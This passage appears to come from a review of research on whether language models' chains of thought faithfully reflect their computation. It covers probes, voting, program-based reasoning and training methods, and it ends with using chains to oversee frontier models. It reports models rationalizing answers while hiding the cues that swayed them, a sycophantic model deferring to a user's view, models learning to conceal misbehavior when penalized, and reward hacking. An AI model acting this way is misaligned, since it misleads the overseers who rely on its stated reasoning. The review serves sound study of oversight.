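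Du and colleagues' resampling results can be misread in a similar way. With thinking on, 61% of Qwen3 1.7B's responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step onward, compared with 24% with thinking off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the model wrote out the rest of its reasoning in every continuation they sampled, so a high chance of success from the first step may only mean that the model reliably solves the problem when it can write out the steps.

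A probe may also detect something other than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a chain often names several candidates, and that just before it names one, the activations must contain the information needed to write it. They tested this with puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token before the wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer.

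| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate about to appear | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The probe could easily read the final answer from the model's internal activity only when the model was about to write it. The probe's accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% one token before.

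The finding does not account for the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe like Boppana and colleagues', the final answer was easier to read than the next option, and it was readable before the chain had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time, so the probe wasn't just solving the questions itself. The model, the task and the probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed, so nobody yet knows which difference reversed the result.

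### Turning activations into words

The probes above predict an answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to predict whether a whole chain is faithful. Their detector, VERITAS, relies on a technique called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. The lens translates activations in the middle of the model into words:

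Word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the set of activations at one layer and token. J estimates how a small change in h affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. W is what the model normally uses to convert the final layer into a score for every token, norm rescales the values before that step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write, now or later. In the dosing chain, "maximum" might rank high while the model is still writing out the multiplication. Because J is an average, it may be inaccurate for a particular chain.

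VERITAS divides each chain into five parts. It compares pairs of faithful and unfaithful chains for the same question to find the words that best distinguish them at each layer and in each part. Words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly present inside the model for faithful chains. A simple classifier then uses how strongly these words appear, where they appear, and how the pattern changes across layers and over the chain.

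In a separate analysis of TruthfulQA, Wang and colleagues put the chain's visible words into the same form as the model's internal activity and plotted the two together. The curves were more alike in faithful chains than in unfaithful ones, particularly near the end. The classifier doesn't use this comparison.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on faithful chains and on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 0.5. The activations come from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. BonaFide consists of hint tests, and HLE-Bio consists of very hard biomedical questions.

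| Questions | Small model reading the chain | Probe on the last token | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| AQuA | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
| LogiQA | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

VERITAS averages 0.749 here and 0.737 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. These scores come from its best configurations, so they may be somewhat optimistic. A stronger reading model might also have narrowed the gap. Suppose a hospital had 1,000 chains, 100 of them unfaithful, and used a detector that correctly classified 75% of the faithful chains and 75% of the unfaithful ones. The detector would flag 75 unfaithful chains and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four warnings would be false.

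The faithfulness labels are a bigger problem. BonaFide uses the verbalization criterion again, counting a chain that followed a misleading hint as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. For the other four sets, experts judged the chains by reading them. The experts agreed well with one another, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because readers can judge only what the text shows. A detector trained on such labels learns to reproduce them, including any mistakes.

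VERITAS also mostly examines activations from models that didn't write the chains. The chains came from models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose activations outsiders can't see. Wang and colleagues fed the finished chains to Qwen3 and Llama and recorded those models' activations. This can show how another model processes an unfaithful chain, but not what GPT-4o-mini computed while writing it.

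*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about this limit. Lv, Zhao and colleagues also score chains from internal activity, but claim to measure only "observable" faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning is valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. They distinguish this from causal faithfulness, which concerns the computation that caused the answer.

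### Checking what a probe has found

A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes can test this. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did so with a probe for whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases, the probe could predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The chain of thought then often justified the new decision. These reversals are much stronger evidence of an early decision than prediction alone, although where only 7% of decisions were reversed, the direction controls little of the behavior.

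Han and colleagues tried something similar on their puzzles. They pushed the activations toward a different answer at the point where the model writes its answer, but none of 400 answers changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the direction mattered anywhere else. They then replaced all the activations at one layer, just before the model named a candidate, with those from just before it named another. The model went on to name the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the chain. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that an intervention can control the next name in a chain without controlling the conclusion.

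A negative result from a probe is just as hard to interpret. Han and colleagues tested whether their probe could detect a final answer by adding an artificial signal for it to the activations. The probe detected the signal at a tenth of full strength, but the model may still encode its answer in a form the probe would miss.

A hospital would face the same difficulties if it trained a probe to detect whether its model had applied the daily maximum. Because the maximum changes the dose only for heavier patients, the probe might learn to recognize those patients instead. The hospital would need to test the probe on heavy patients for whom the model failed to apply the maximum, and then alter the activations to see whether the dose changed.

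## Whether voting makes the stated reasoning more faithful

Self-consistency samples each chain separately and counts the answers afterwards, so voting can't change a chain's text or how the model produced it. It can only change which chains match the final answer. A chain with the winning answer is more likely to be faithful than a single sample if rationalized chains usually lose the vote, and less likely if they usually win.

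### Whether rationalized chains scatter

The usual explanation for why voting raises accuracy, repeated in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that correct chains converge on the same answer while mistaken ones reach different answers. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) hypothesizes that voting also removes unfaithful chains, because they start from gut instincts that vary.

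Suppose 40% of the dosing chains do the calculation and reach 4,000 mg, while the other 60% justify a guess. If the guesses spread evenly over six wrong doses, each wrong dose gets 10% of the chains. A vote over 40 samples then returns 4,000 mg about 99% of the time, and every chain that gave that answer did the calculation.

But "incorrect" and "unfaithful" mean different things. The copying model rationalizes 4,000 mg in every sample, so its unfaithful chains all agree on the right answer. Another model might overlook the maximum every time and faithfully follow its own steps to the wrong answer, 4,200 mg.

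Rationalized chains can also agree on a wrong answer if something in the question or the model's weights biases all of them. Suppose the pharmacist's note gives each sample a 60% chance of answering 4,200 mg and a 40% chance of answering 4,000 mg, and no chain mentions the note. The table shows how often the final answer is 4,200 mg with this note, a weaker note and no note.

| | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 41 |
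|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 10% | 1% | Almost never |
| Weaker note | 40% | 32% | 10% |
| Stronger note | 60% | 68% | 90% |

The stronger note adds 50 percentage points to the chance of a wrong dose with one sample, and about 90 points with a vote over 41 samples. The weaker note adds 30 points with one sample but only about 10 with 41. With two possible answers, voting weakens the effect of a bias if the wrong answer still appears in less than half of the samples, and strengthens it if the wrong answer appears in more than half.

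Arcuschin and colleagues' reversed questions show a bias of the second kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one question in 99% of runs and to its opposite in 63%. With a single sample of each question, it would answer no to both about 62% of the time. With a majority vote over 41 samples of each, it would do so about 96% of the time. Raising the sampling temperature didn't remove such biases either. GPT-4o-mini's share of unfaithful pairs was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3 and 12.7% at 1.0.

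These pairs can't show how common shared biases are, though, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. Its accuracy on the worse question was therefore at most 50%, so the criterion selects errors that a vote is unlikely to correct and excludes most errors that vary from sample to sample.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives mixed evidence on the premise that rationalized chains reach different answers. Models gave the same answer with and without a chain mostly on questions where they already held a strong belief. If such answers are rationalized, as researchers often assume, their chains should agree. But the paper found unfaithfulness more often on questions where the model's belief was weak, and a vote has more room to help on those questions.

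Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned cue affects the text of a chain. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions along with a professor's wrong opinion. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain that followed the opinion without mentioning it. They then removed the opinion, gave the model the beginning of that chain and had it complete the rest 100 times. The model gave the professor's answer more often when it received more of the chain, and the increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Across all the chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. A reader may therefore find no single faulty step, and more samples won't average out the bias because the cue biases them in the same direction.

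### What a vote leaves to show the reader

A vote over 41 samples produces an answer and perhaps 25 chains that end in it. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) object that voting makes a model harder to interpret because no single chain can serve as the explanation.

The chains behind the winning answer may use incompatible reasoning. One might reach 4,200 mg without considering the maximum, while another misreads the maximum as 4,500 mg and concludes that 4,200 mg is allowed. For an 80 kg patient, the first chain's reasoning would give 4,800 mg and the second's 4,500 mg. Each chain may faithfully describe how its own sample was reached, but the system answered 4,200 mg because more chains gave that answer than any other.

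A single chain also usually doesn't decide the vote. With two possible answers, changing one chain's answer changes the result only if the other chains are tied. If each chain has a 60% chance of ending in 4,200 mg, the others are tied 35% of the time with five samples and 6% of the time with 41. So even when a chain's reasoning was necessary for its own answer, the system would usually have given the same final answer without that reasoning. An accurate account of the system would report the vote count and the different lines of reasoning behind the votes.

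Developers who want to show just one chain have to select it, and the chain doesn't describe how it was selected. In *Reasoning Aware Self-Consistency*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to predict whether a chain's answer was correct from features such as the chain's length, its number of steps and how many words it shared with the question. From the chains that reached the winning answer, their system shows the one with the highest score, which they call the most faithful.

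On 200 questions, people rated the selected chains 4.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for randomly chosen chains that reached the correct answer. The selected chains also scored better on automatic comparisons with reference chains the team wrote by hand. Both methods measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, a problem Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. The copying model's textbook arithmetic could score very well on both. Choosing the most convincing chain could also make an unfaithful explanation harder to spot.

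Yoran and colleagues instead replace the vote with another call to a language model, which reads the steps of five chains and writes a new chain and answer. One question was whether the film director Brad Peyton needed to know about seismology. The vote returned no, although one of the chains behind that answer included the fact that seismology is the study of earthquakes. The second model combined that fact with others about Peyton and his film *San Andreas* to reach the correct answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, the method scored 0.6 to 5.7 points higher than a vote over five chains on all seven sets of questions. Yoran and colleagues rated more than 82% of its explanations as high quality.

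The reader then gets one chain that the model wrote before the final answer, so the chain may have helped produce that answer. The ratings don't show that it did, and the second model can rationalize too. If none of the five chains mentions the pharmacist, the reader can't tell from them that the note affected the dose.

The chains a voting system discards may contain useful evidence. Zaman and Srivastava usually found at least one chain that mentioned the professor's opinion among 16 from Gemma 3 4B, though the chance was below 50% for the two Llama models. A hospital could search every chain for mentions of the pharmacist before discarding any, but finding none would be weak evidence that the note had no effect.

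### An experiment with four models

Mehta measured faithfulness on 100 GSM8K problems, sampling 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem. The measure is a variant of the early-answering test that leaves out the whole chain. The model also answers each problem directly at temperature 0, and a chain scores 1 if its answer differs from the direct answer and 0 if it matches. The table shows the results.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Average faithfulness score |
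|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 → 90 → 86 | 0.540 → 0.510 → 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 → 74.3 → 74.3 | 0.270 → 0.891 → 0.661 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98 → 99 → 98 | 0.440 → 0.476 → 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 → 86 → 83 | 0.260 → 0.212 → 0.217 |

Mehta suggests that Claude "overthinks", second-guessing correct answers when it has to write several chains. But the chains are independent samples from the same prompt at the same temperature, so nothing tells Claude whether it is writing one chain or one of five. If a chain has a probability p of scoring 1, the expected average over five chains is

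(p + p + p + p + p) / 5 = p

The number of samples affects only how much the average varies by chance. With one chain for each of 100 problems, a score of 0.27 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so chance can't plausibly explain a rise to 0.89, and something else must have differed between the runs.

The direct answers are one possible source. In the one-sample run, 78 of Claude's chains were right and only 27 gave a different answer from the direct one, so at least 51 direct answers must have been right. In the five-sample run, the vote was right 74.3% of the time. If the direct answers stayed the same, the vote must have matched them on at least 25% of the problems. Yet only about 11% of the chains in that run matched the direct answer, which is possible only if two matching chains out of five were enough to win nearly all of those votes.

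More likely, some direct answers changed or went missing. A failed request could have returned a blank, and a program that only checks whether two answers differ would then score every chain for that problem as faithful. Mehta gives no rule for blank replies, so this explanation is unproven.

Other figures also suggest errors in the data or the analysis:

- With 100 problems, accuracy can't be 74.3%, and an average over 500 chains can't be 0.891. Both figures would fit 35 or 70 problems, although Mehta's breakdown by difficulty counts all 100.
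- Mehta reports an effect size of 2.73 for Claude's rise at five samples. By the formula in the paper, scores of 0 and 1 with these averages can't give more than about 2.
- The paper counts 26 model calls per problem, which covers the 1 + 5 + 20 chains but leaves none for the direct answers.

The accuracies are suspicious too. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% with one chain, below the 85.7% that Google's PaLM 2-L reached on GSM8K in 2023, while DeepSeek scored 98% on the same 100 problems. The program that extracted the answers may be partly responsible. If it found neither a boxed answer nor the words "the answer is", it searched for a number after an equals sign at the end of a line, which could be an intermediate result. Extracting the wrong number would make a correct chain look wrong, and usually also make it look faithful.

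Even with perfect data, the score would be misleading on easy questions. In one of Mehta's examples, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. Five chains answered 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10. If the model's direct answer was 10, the three wrong chains count as faithful and the two right ones as unfaithful, so a model whose direct answer is right can raise its faithfulness score only by making mistakes in its chains.

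The results for the other models give little reason to think that voting affects faithfulness. The changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's rise at 20 samples was significant (p = 0.018), but with eight comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low in about one experiment in seven.

An experiment could instead score only the chains that reached the winning answer, since those can change with the number of samples. It would also need a better measure of faithfulness, such as whether the chains mention a cue that affected the answer.

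### Consistency across questions

Repeated samples with the pharmacist's note can't show its effect unless they are compared with samples without it. Suppose the model gives the wrong dose, 4,200 mg, in 60% of samples with the note and 10% without it. A vote over 80 samples with the note would return the wrong dose more than 95% of the time. If the hospital instead split the 80 samples evenly between prompts with and without the note, it would expect a difference of 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18, which would show that the note affects the answer.

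Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train and evaluate models on such relations between answers to different questions. They call this property "self-consistency" too, but it concerns related inputs, whereas the voting method uses repeated samples of one input. They express it with a score for a pair of questions x₁ and x₂ and the model's answers y₁ and y₂:

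φ = 1(if R(x₁, x₂), then S(y₁, y₂)) − 1

R is a relation between the questions, and S is the relation that should then hold between the answers. The score is 0 if the answers satisfy S and −1 if they don't. For the pharmacist's note, R means that the two prompts differ only in someone's opinion, and S means that the doses are the same. In other cases the answer should change in a particular way, such as the dose falling from 4,000 to 3,000 mg if the patient weighs 50 kg instead of 70 kg.

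Pres and colleagues propose testing a chain of thought by changing the factors it presents as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the chain implies. In the dosing chain, the total of 4,200 mg exceeds the maximum, so the answer is 4,000 mg. If the tester raises the maximum to 5,000 mg, the chain implies an answer of 4,200 mg, but the copying model would answer 5,000 mg. Sampling the original question any number of times could miss this difference, because both models answer 4,000 mg every time. Hase and Potts use a related test as a training signal.

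Comparing related questions can also uncover influences that no chain mentions. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3 8B decide whether to interview a job applicant. They varied only the name on the resume, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity, and generated 500 chains for each version. Chains virtually never mention gender or ethnic bias. But some kinds of statement, such as a remark that the applicant was overqualified, reliably influenced the decision, and the researchers could compare how often each kind appeared for each name. A vote over the chains for one name would have discarded that evidence.

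Voting can still help with these comparisons by reducing noise. If the model gives the right dose in 70% of samples for each of two prompts, single answers will often differ by chance, but the winning answers from two large votes will usually agree. The hospital should also compare how often each answer appears. A note that raises the share of 4,200 mg answers from 10% to 40% usually leaves the winning answer unchanged, so comparing only the winners would miss its effect.

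A tester also has to decide which questions to compare and how their answers should relate. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy a consistency rule in unhelpful ways, such as answering so cautiously that its answers never conflict. They also cite an experiment in which training for consistency made models more likely to agree with users.

A chain can even be consistent with the model's answers to every related question and still misdescribe the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it carried the 1 when adding, but Lindsey and colleagues traced its computation and found a different method. Carrying the 1 gives the correct result for any sum, so asking for more sums would have revealed no inconsistency as long as Claude added correctly.

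## Methods for making stated reasoning more faithful

To make chains of thought more faithful, developers have to change how the model reaches its answers or what it writes about them. Self-consistency voting, which only picks the most common answer, doesn't change the chains.

### Letting a program compute the answer

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the work between a language model and ordinary software. The model translates the question into a program with comments, and an interpreter runs the program to get the answer. For the dosing question, the model might write this in Python:

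```python
# 1. How large is one dose? (15 mg per kg, 70 kg)
dose = 15 * 70
# 2. How many doses are there in a day? (one every six hours)
doses_per_day = 24 // 6
# 3. What is the daily total? (depends on 1 and 2)
total = dose * doses_per_day
# 4. How much should the patient receive? (depends on 3, maximum 4,000 mg)
answer = min(total, 4000)
```

The interpreter computes 4,000 from these lines only, so the program is necessarily a faithful account of the calculation. Copying is also easier to spot, because a model that took the figure from the question would probably write `answer = 4000`. A doctor who wants the dose for a 50 kg patient can change 70 to 50 and rerun the program, which gives 3,000 mg.

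Lyu and colleagues compared programs with ordinary chains of thought on ten sets of questions, using OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with greedy decoding. Programs did better on nine. The table shows accuracy in percent on five of the ten sets.

| Questions | Ordinary chain | Program |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| AQuA | 42.1 | 47.2 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships | 48.5 | 58.9 |
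| StrategyQA | 72.5 | 63.0 |

On the arithmetic dataset GSM8K, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5% when the model had to state the result of its own program instead of having an interpreter run it. Two methods from the same period, program-aided language models and Program of Thoughts, also have the model write Python, but without Faithful CoT's structured comments. In Lyu and colleagues' reimplementation, their accuracy was within two points of Faithful CoT's on six of the ten datasets.

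The loss on StrategyQA has several causes. The programs were in Datalog, a logic programming language that was probably rare in the model's training data. Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that only the ordinary chain of thought got right, and found that 29% of the programs' errors involved syntax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* also mentions syntax errors as a weakness of external solvers, and describes SymbCoT, in which a language model acts as the solver too. That model may work around a syntax error, but it can also ignore the program, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to follow from it.

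Many StrategyQA questions also depend more on facts than on calculation. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model must supply both densities, and the solver only compares them. The facts can be wrong even when the answer is right. The model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but wrote in one step that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Human annotators examined chains that had reached the right answer and judged 92% fully correct for mathematics problems, but only 67% for StrategyQA.

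Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the stage that runs the program, and call the translation stage opaque. If the pharmacist's note leads the model to write `answer = total`, the program shows how the system got 4,200 mg, but not why the model left out the maximum. The comments aren't guaranteed to be faithful either, since the interpreter skips them. A comment could mention the maximum even if the line of code below it doesn't use it.

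*Logic-LM* (2023) also has the model formulate the problem and a solver work out the answer, in this case for problems in formal logic. It describes the reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly. That condition concerns correctness rather than faithfulness, since a solver follows a wrong formulation as exactly as a right one.

### Answering subquestions separately

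*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) kept the reasoning in words but limited the context given to the model at each step. In its factored decomposition method, the model first writes a list of subquestions, then answers each one in a new prompt that leaves out the original question. It can insert those answers into later subquestions. Finally, it answers the original question using all the subquestions and their answers.

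One subquestion for the dosing problem might be "How much is 15 mg per kilogram for a patient who weighs 70 kg?" The prompt for this subquestion doesn't contain the pharmacist's note, so the note can't affect the answer of 1,050 mg.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets. They compared factored decomposition with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single prompt. Figures are in percent, except in the last row, which is in percentage points.

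| Measure | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one prompt | Subquestions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Factored decomposition, which answers each subquestion in a separate prompt, reduced the harm from a wrong suggestion by more than half, but its accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. That loss was two thirds of chain-of-thought's gain over worked examples without reasoning, which scored 79.7%. One problem was that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

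The suggestion still had some effect because it is in the model's context both when the model writes the subquestions and when it gives the final answer. In the dosing case, the model could leave out the subquestion about the maximum, or include it and then not use the answer.

The two tests give conflicting results for subquestions in a single prompt. Planted mistakes changed three times as many answers as with an ordinary chain, but the user's suggestion did more harm. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged their measures and rated this version more faithful than an ordinary chain, but a hospital worried that staff opinions could sway the model would care more about the suggestion test. Greater sensitivity to planted mistakes may also partly mean that the model is worse at noticing and correcting errors. In a further test, where the right answer to every worked example was A, none of the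 three methods lost more than 2.8 points, and the differences between them were small.

### Asking for faithful reasoning

It would be much simpler to tell the model to reason faithfully. Hase and Potts tried this with Qwen3 235B on two-option MMLU questions that contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second model, the simulator, read the chain and the answer and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If a chain admits that the professor's opinion changed the answer, the simulator should predict the other option. The score was

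G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A simulator that detects 36% of the influenced answers and wrongly flags none of the others scores 0.6. One that never flags an answer as influenced by a cue scores 0, no matter how rare influenced answers are.

Hase and Potts compared their standard prompt with four others, which told the model to do one of the following:

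- begin with general principles and apply them to the problem
- give an exhaustive account of its reasoning
- be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, leaving out nothing that was causally important
- reason so that a simulator could predict its answer to an altered question, which might contain different evidence or hints

The description of the test worked best and raised G by 11.1 points, while training, described below, raised it by 35.9. Some of the gain from the prompt may have come from its mention of hints, which indicated what kind of influence to report. Mehta's instruction to report cues also led models to report cues that weren't there, so prompts of this kind need to be checked for false reports.

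The experiment may underestimate how much instructions can improve faithfulness. The standard prompt told the model to make sure its reasoning supported its final answer, and the prompts about faithfulness and the simulator ended with the same sentence. That sentence could lead a model that follows a professor's opinion to argue for its answer instead of disclosing that it followed the opinion.

Hase and Potts couldn't run these prompts on GPT-OSS-120B because instructions barely change how the model reasons. They varied its effort setting instead, and G changed little from low to high effort.

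### Rewarding chains that predict behavior

Anthropic's reinforcement learning on correct answers made models mention cues more often, but only up to a point. Hase and Potts reward the chain itself if it lets the simulator predict the model's behavior. They call the method counterfactual simulation training, and it works as follows:

1. Pair each question with an altered version, such as the same question without the cue.
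2. Have the model answer both.
3. Give the simulator the original question with the model's chain and answer, and have it predict the answer to the altered question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the chain, with up to ten attempts, until the simulator gets it right.
5. Train the model to write the successful chains and avoid the failed ones, then repeat the process for up to six rounds.

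Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the training minimizes

L = −R log p(successful chain) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(failed chain))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a chain and its answer. The weight R is 5 when a prediction is wrong given the answer alone but right when the chain is added.

One question asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat the donut her husband had been saving. The user thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion, argued that the act was a minor matter and answered no. After training, it called the act clearly inconsiderate and wrote that it would answer yes, but then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and still answered no. The method aims only to make the chain of thought show when the model follows a cue, not to stop the model from following it.

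Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B separately on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, each with 640 to 1,000 training questions. G rose by 31 to 48 points. On the logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The gains carried over to kinds of cue left out of training and to new subjects. After training on MMLU, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B improved from 0.25 to 0.72 on medical board exam questions. Accuracy usually changed by no more than one or two points.

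Rewriting the failed chains made a large difference. Reinforcement learning without this step took more than ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two, and its G on new cues leveled off at about 67%, compared with 81% for the full method. Without rewriting, the average chain also grew from 137 words to 187, while with rewriting its length barely changed.

The method did much worse with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3 235B, G rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favor an option. If a note marked 4,000 mg as wrong without proposing another dose, the trained model might well follow the note without mentioning it.

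Gains were also small for more general changes to the question, such as asking for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points on the logic questions and didn't rise on MMLU. On two of the other sets, it improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because the chains had become more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these general changes, nor did training on the general changes help with cues.

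An experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why. They put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it and could only guess which cue to write about. Similarly, a model working out a dose can mention in its chain of thought the note that is in the prompt, but it can't cover every note that might have been there.

### Removing an influence or reporting it

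Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) try to remove the cue's influence instead in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They save the chain the model writes when it answers a question without a cue. Then they add a cue that points to a random option and train the model to write the original chain in response to the new prompt. In the dosing case, the model would learn to write its usual steps whether or not the pharmacist had suggested 4,200 mg.

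The method doesn't need correct answers, which makes it useful where nobody has them. But if the model usually overlooks the maximum, training on its own chains will reinforce that mistake.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer, and tested it on nine biases using other question sets. For most of these biases, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the bias was present. They also gave a control model further training on its own chains of thought for prompts without cues. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

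| Bias | Before training | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| A worked example contains a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

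The training did no better than the control at reducing bias from the order of options, measured by how often the model changed its judgment when the two options were swapped. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore.

After the training, the chains did not mention the remaining influences more often. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which the models had followed a bias, and for most biases no chain mentioned it. For the user's suggestion, mentions fell from 4% to 0%. The training may encourage these omissions, because the model learns from chains written for prompts without the cue, which never mention it. The omissions matter little for suggested answers, which lost most of their effect, but much more for wrong arguments, which kept most of theirs.

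Turpin and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). As Hase and Potts describe it, verbalization fine-tuning starts with chains that conceal the influence of a cue. A language model rewrites them to state that influence, and the original model is trained on the rewritten chains. In Hase and Potts's comparison on MMLU, verbalization fine-tuning raised G by 5 points and their own method raised it by 27. The comparison favors their method because it trains directly on the simulator's predictions, which G also measures.

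Whether to remove an influence or report it depends on whether it should affect the answer. If a model overlooks the maximum dose more often for men, the hospital will want to remove that tendency. But a pharmacist may know something that the prompt leaves out, so a model that ignored pharmacists' opinions would lose good advice along with bad. Reporting the opinion's influence lets the doctor decide, but the dose in the answer may still be wrong, and the doctor has to read the chain of thought to find out.

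### When training teaches only the wording

Any method that rewards the text of a chain may teach a model to look faithful without being so. When developers have penalized chains for revealing misbehavior, models have sometimes learned to hide it and keep misbehaving. Rewarding a model for admitting what influenced its answer could teach it to write "I defer to the pharmacist" whenever a prompt contains a pharmacist's opinion, whether or not that opinion influenced the answer.

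Hase and Potts designed their reward to prevent false admissions that a cue influenced the answer. The reward depends on what the model actually answers without the cue, so a false admission leads the simulator to a wrong prediction and lowers the chain's reward. The low rate of false admissions on the logic questions suggests that the model learned to tell when the cue had influenced its answer and when it hadn't.

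This is a good reply to the worry about indiscriminate admissions, but a correct prediction doesn't establish that the rest of the chain is accurate. The rewriting instructions call for a chain that argues strongly for the answer the model gives without the cue, then announces a change because of the cue. A trained model could write such a chain even if its computation never reached the first answer. The remark that eating the donut was clearly inconsiderate may reflect a judgment the model made and then overrode, or it may be an opening learned from rewritten chains. The simulator would predict the same answer either way. Training on information flow, as in CoT Gradient, carries less of this risk because it doesn't reward any particular wording.

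The reward can also lead a model to follow cues more often, because a chain gets the highest weight mostly when a cue has changed the answer and the chain states this. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could have this effect, and chose 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in sufficiently large models. A hospital that used such training would need to check how often the pharmacist's note changes the dose, as well as how often the chain states that it did.

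It would also need to test influences that the training didn't cover, such as the patient's sex. A model trained to report staff opinions should do well on a hint test that uses them, but the weak results for cues that argue against an option show that doing well may be little evidence that the model reports other influences.

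## Reading the reasoning of frontier models to oversee them

Someone who oversees a model doesn't always need to know its whole computation. A hospital may want to know only whether the pharmacist's note changed the dose, and an AI company only whether a model cheated on a programming task. The chain of thought is then good enough if it reveals that fact. In METR's example, the model wrote that a calculation came from a dream when it came from a clue. The chain is unfaithful about the source, but a reader can still tell that the model used the clue. Conversely, a model that wrote the ball's places in a private code would depend on its chain, but an observer who didn't know the code would learn little from it.

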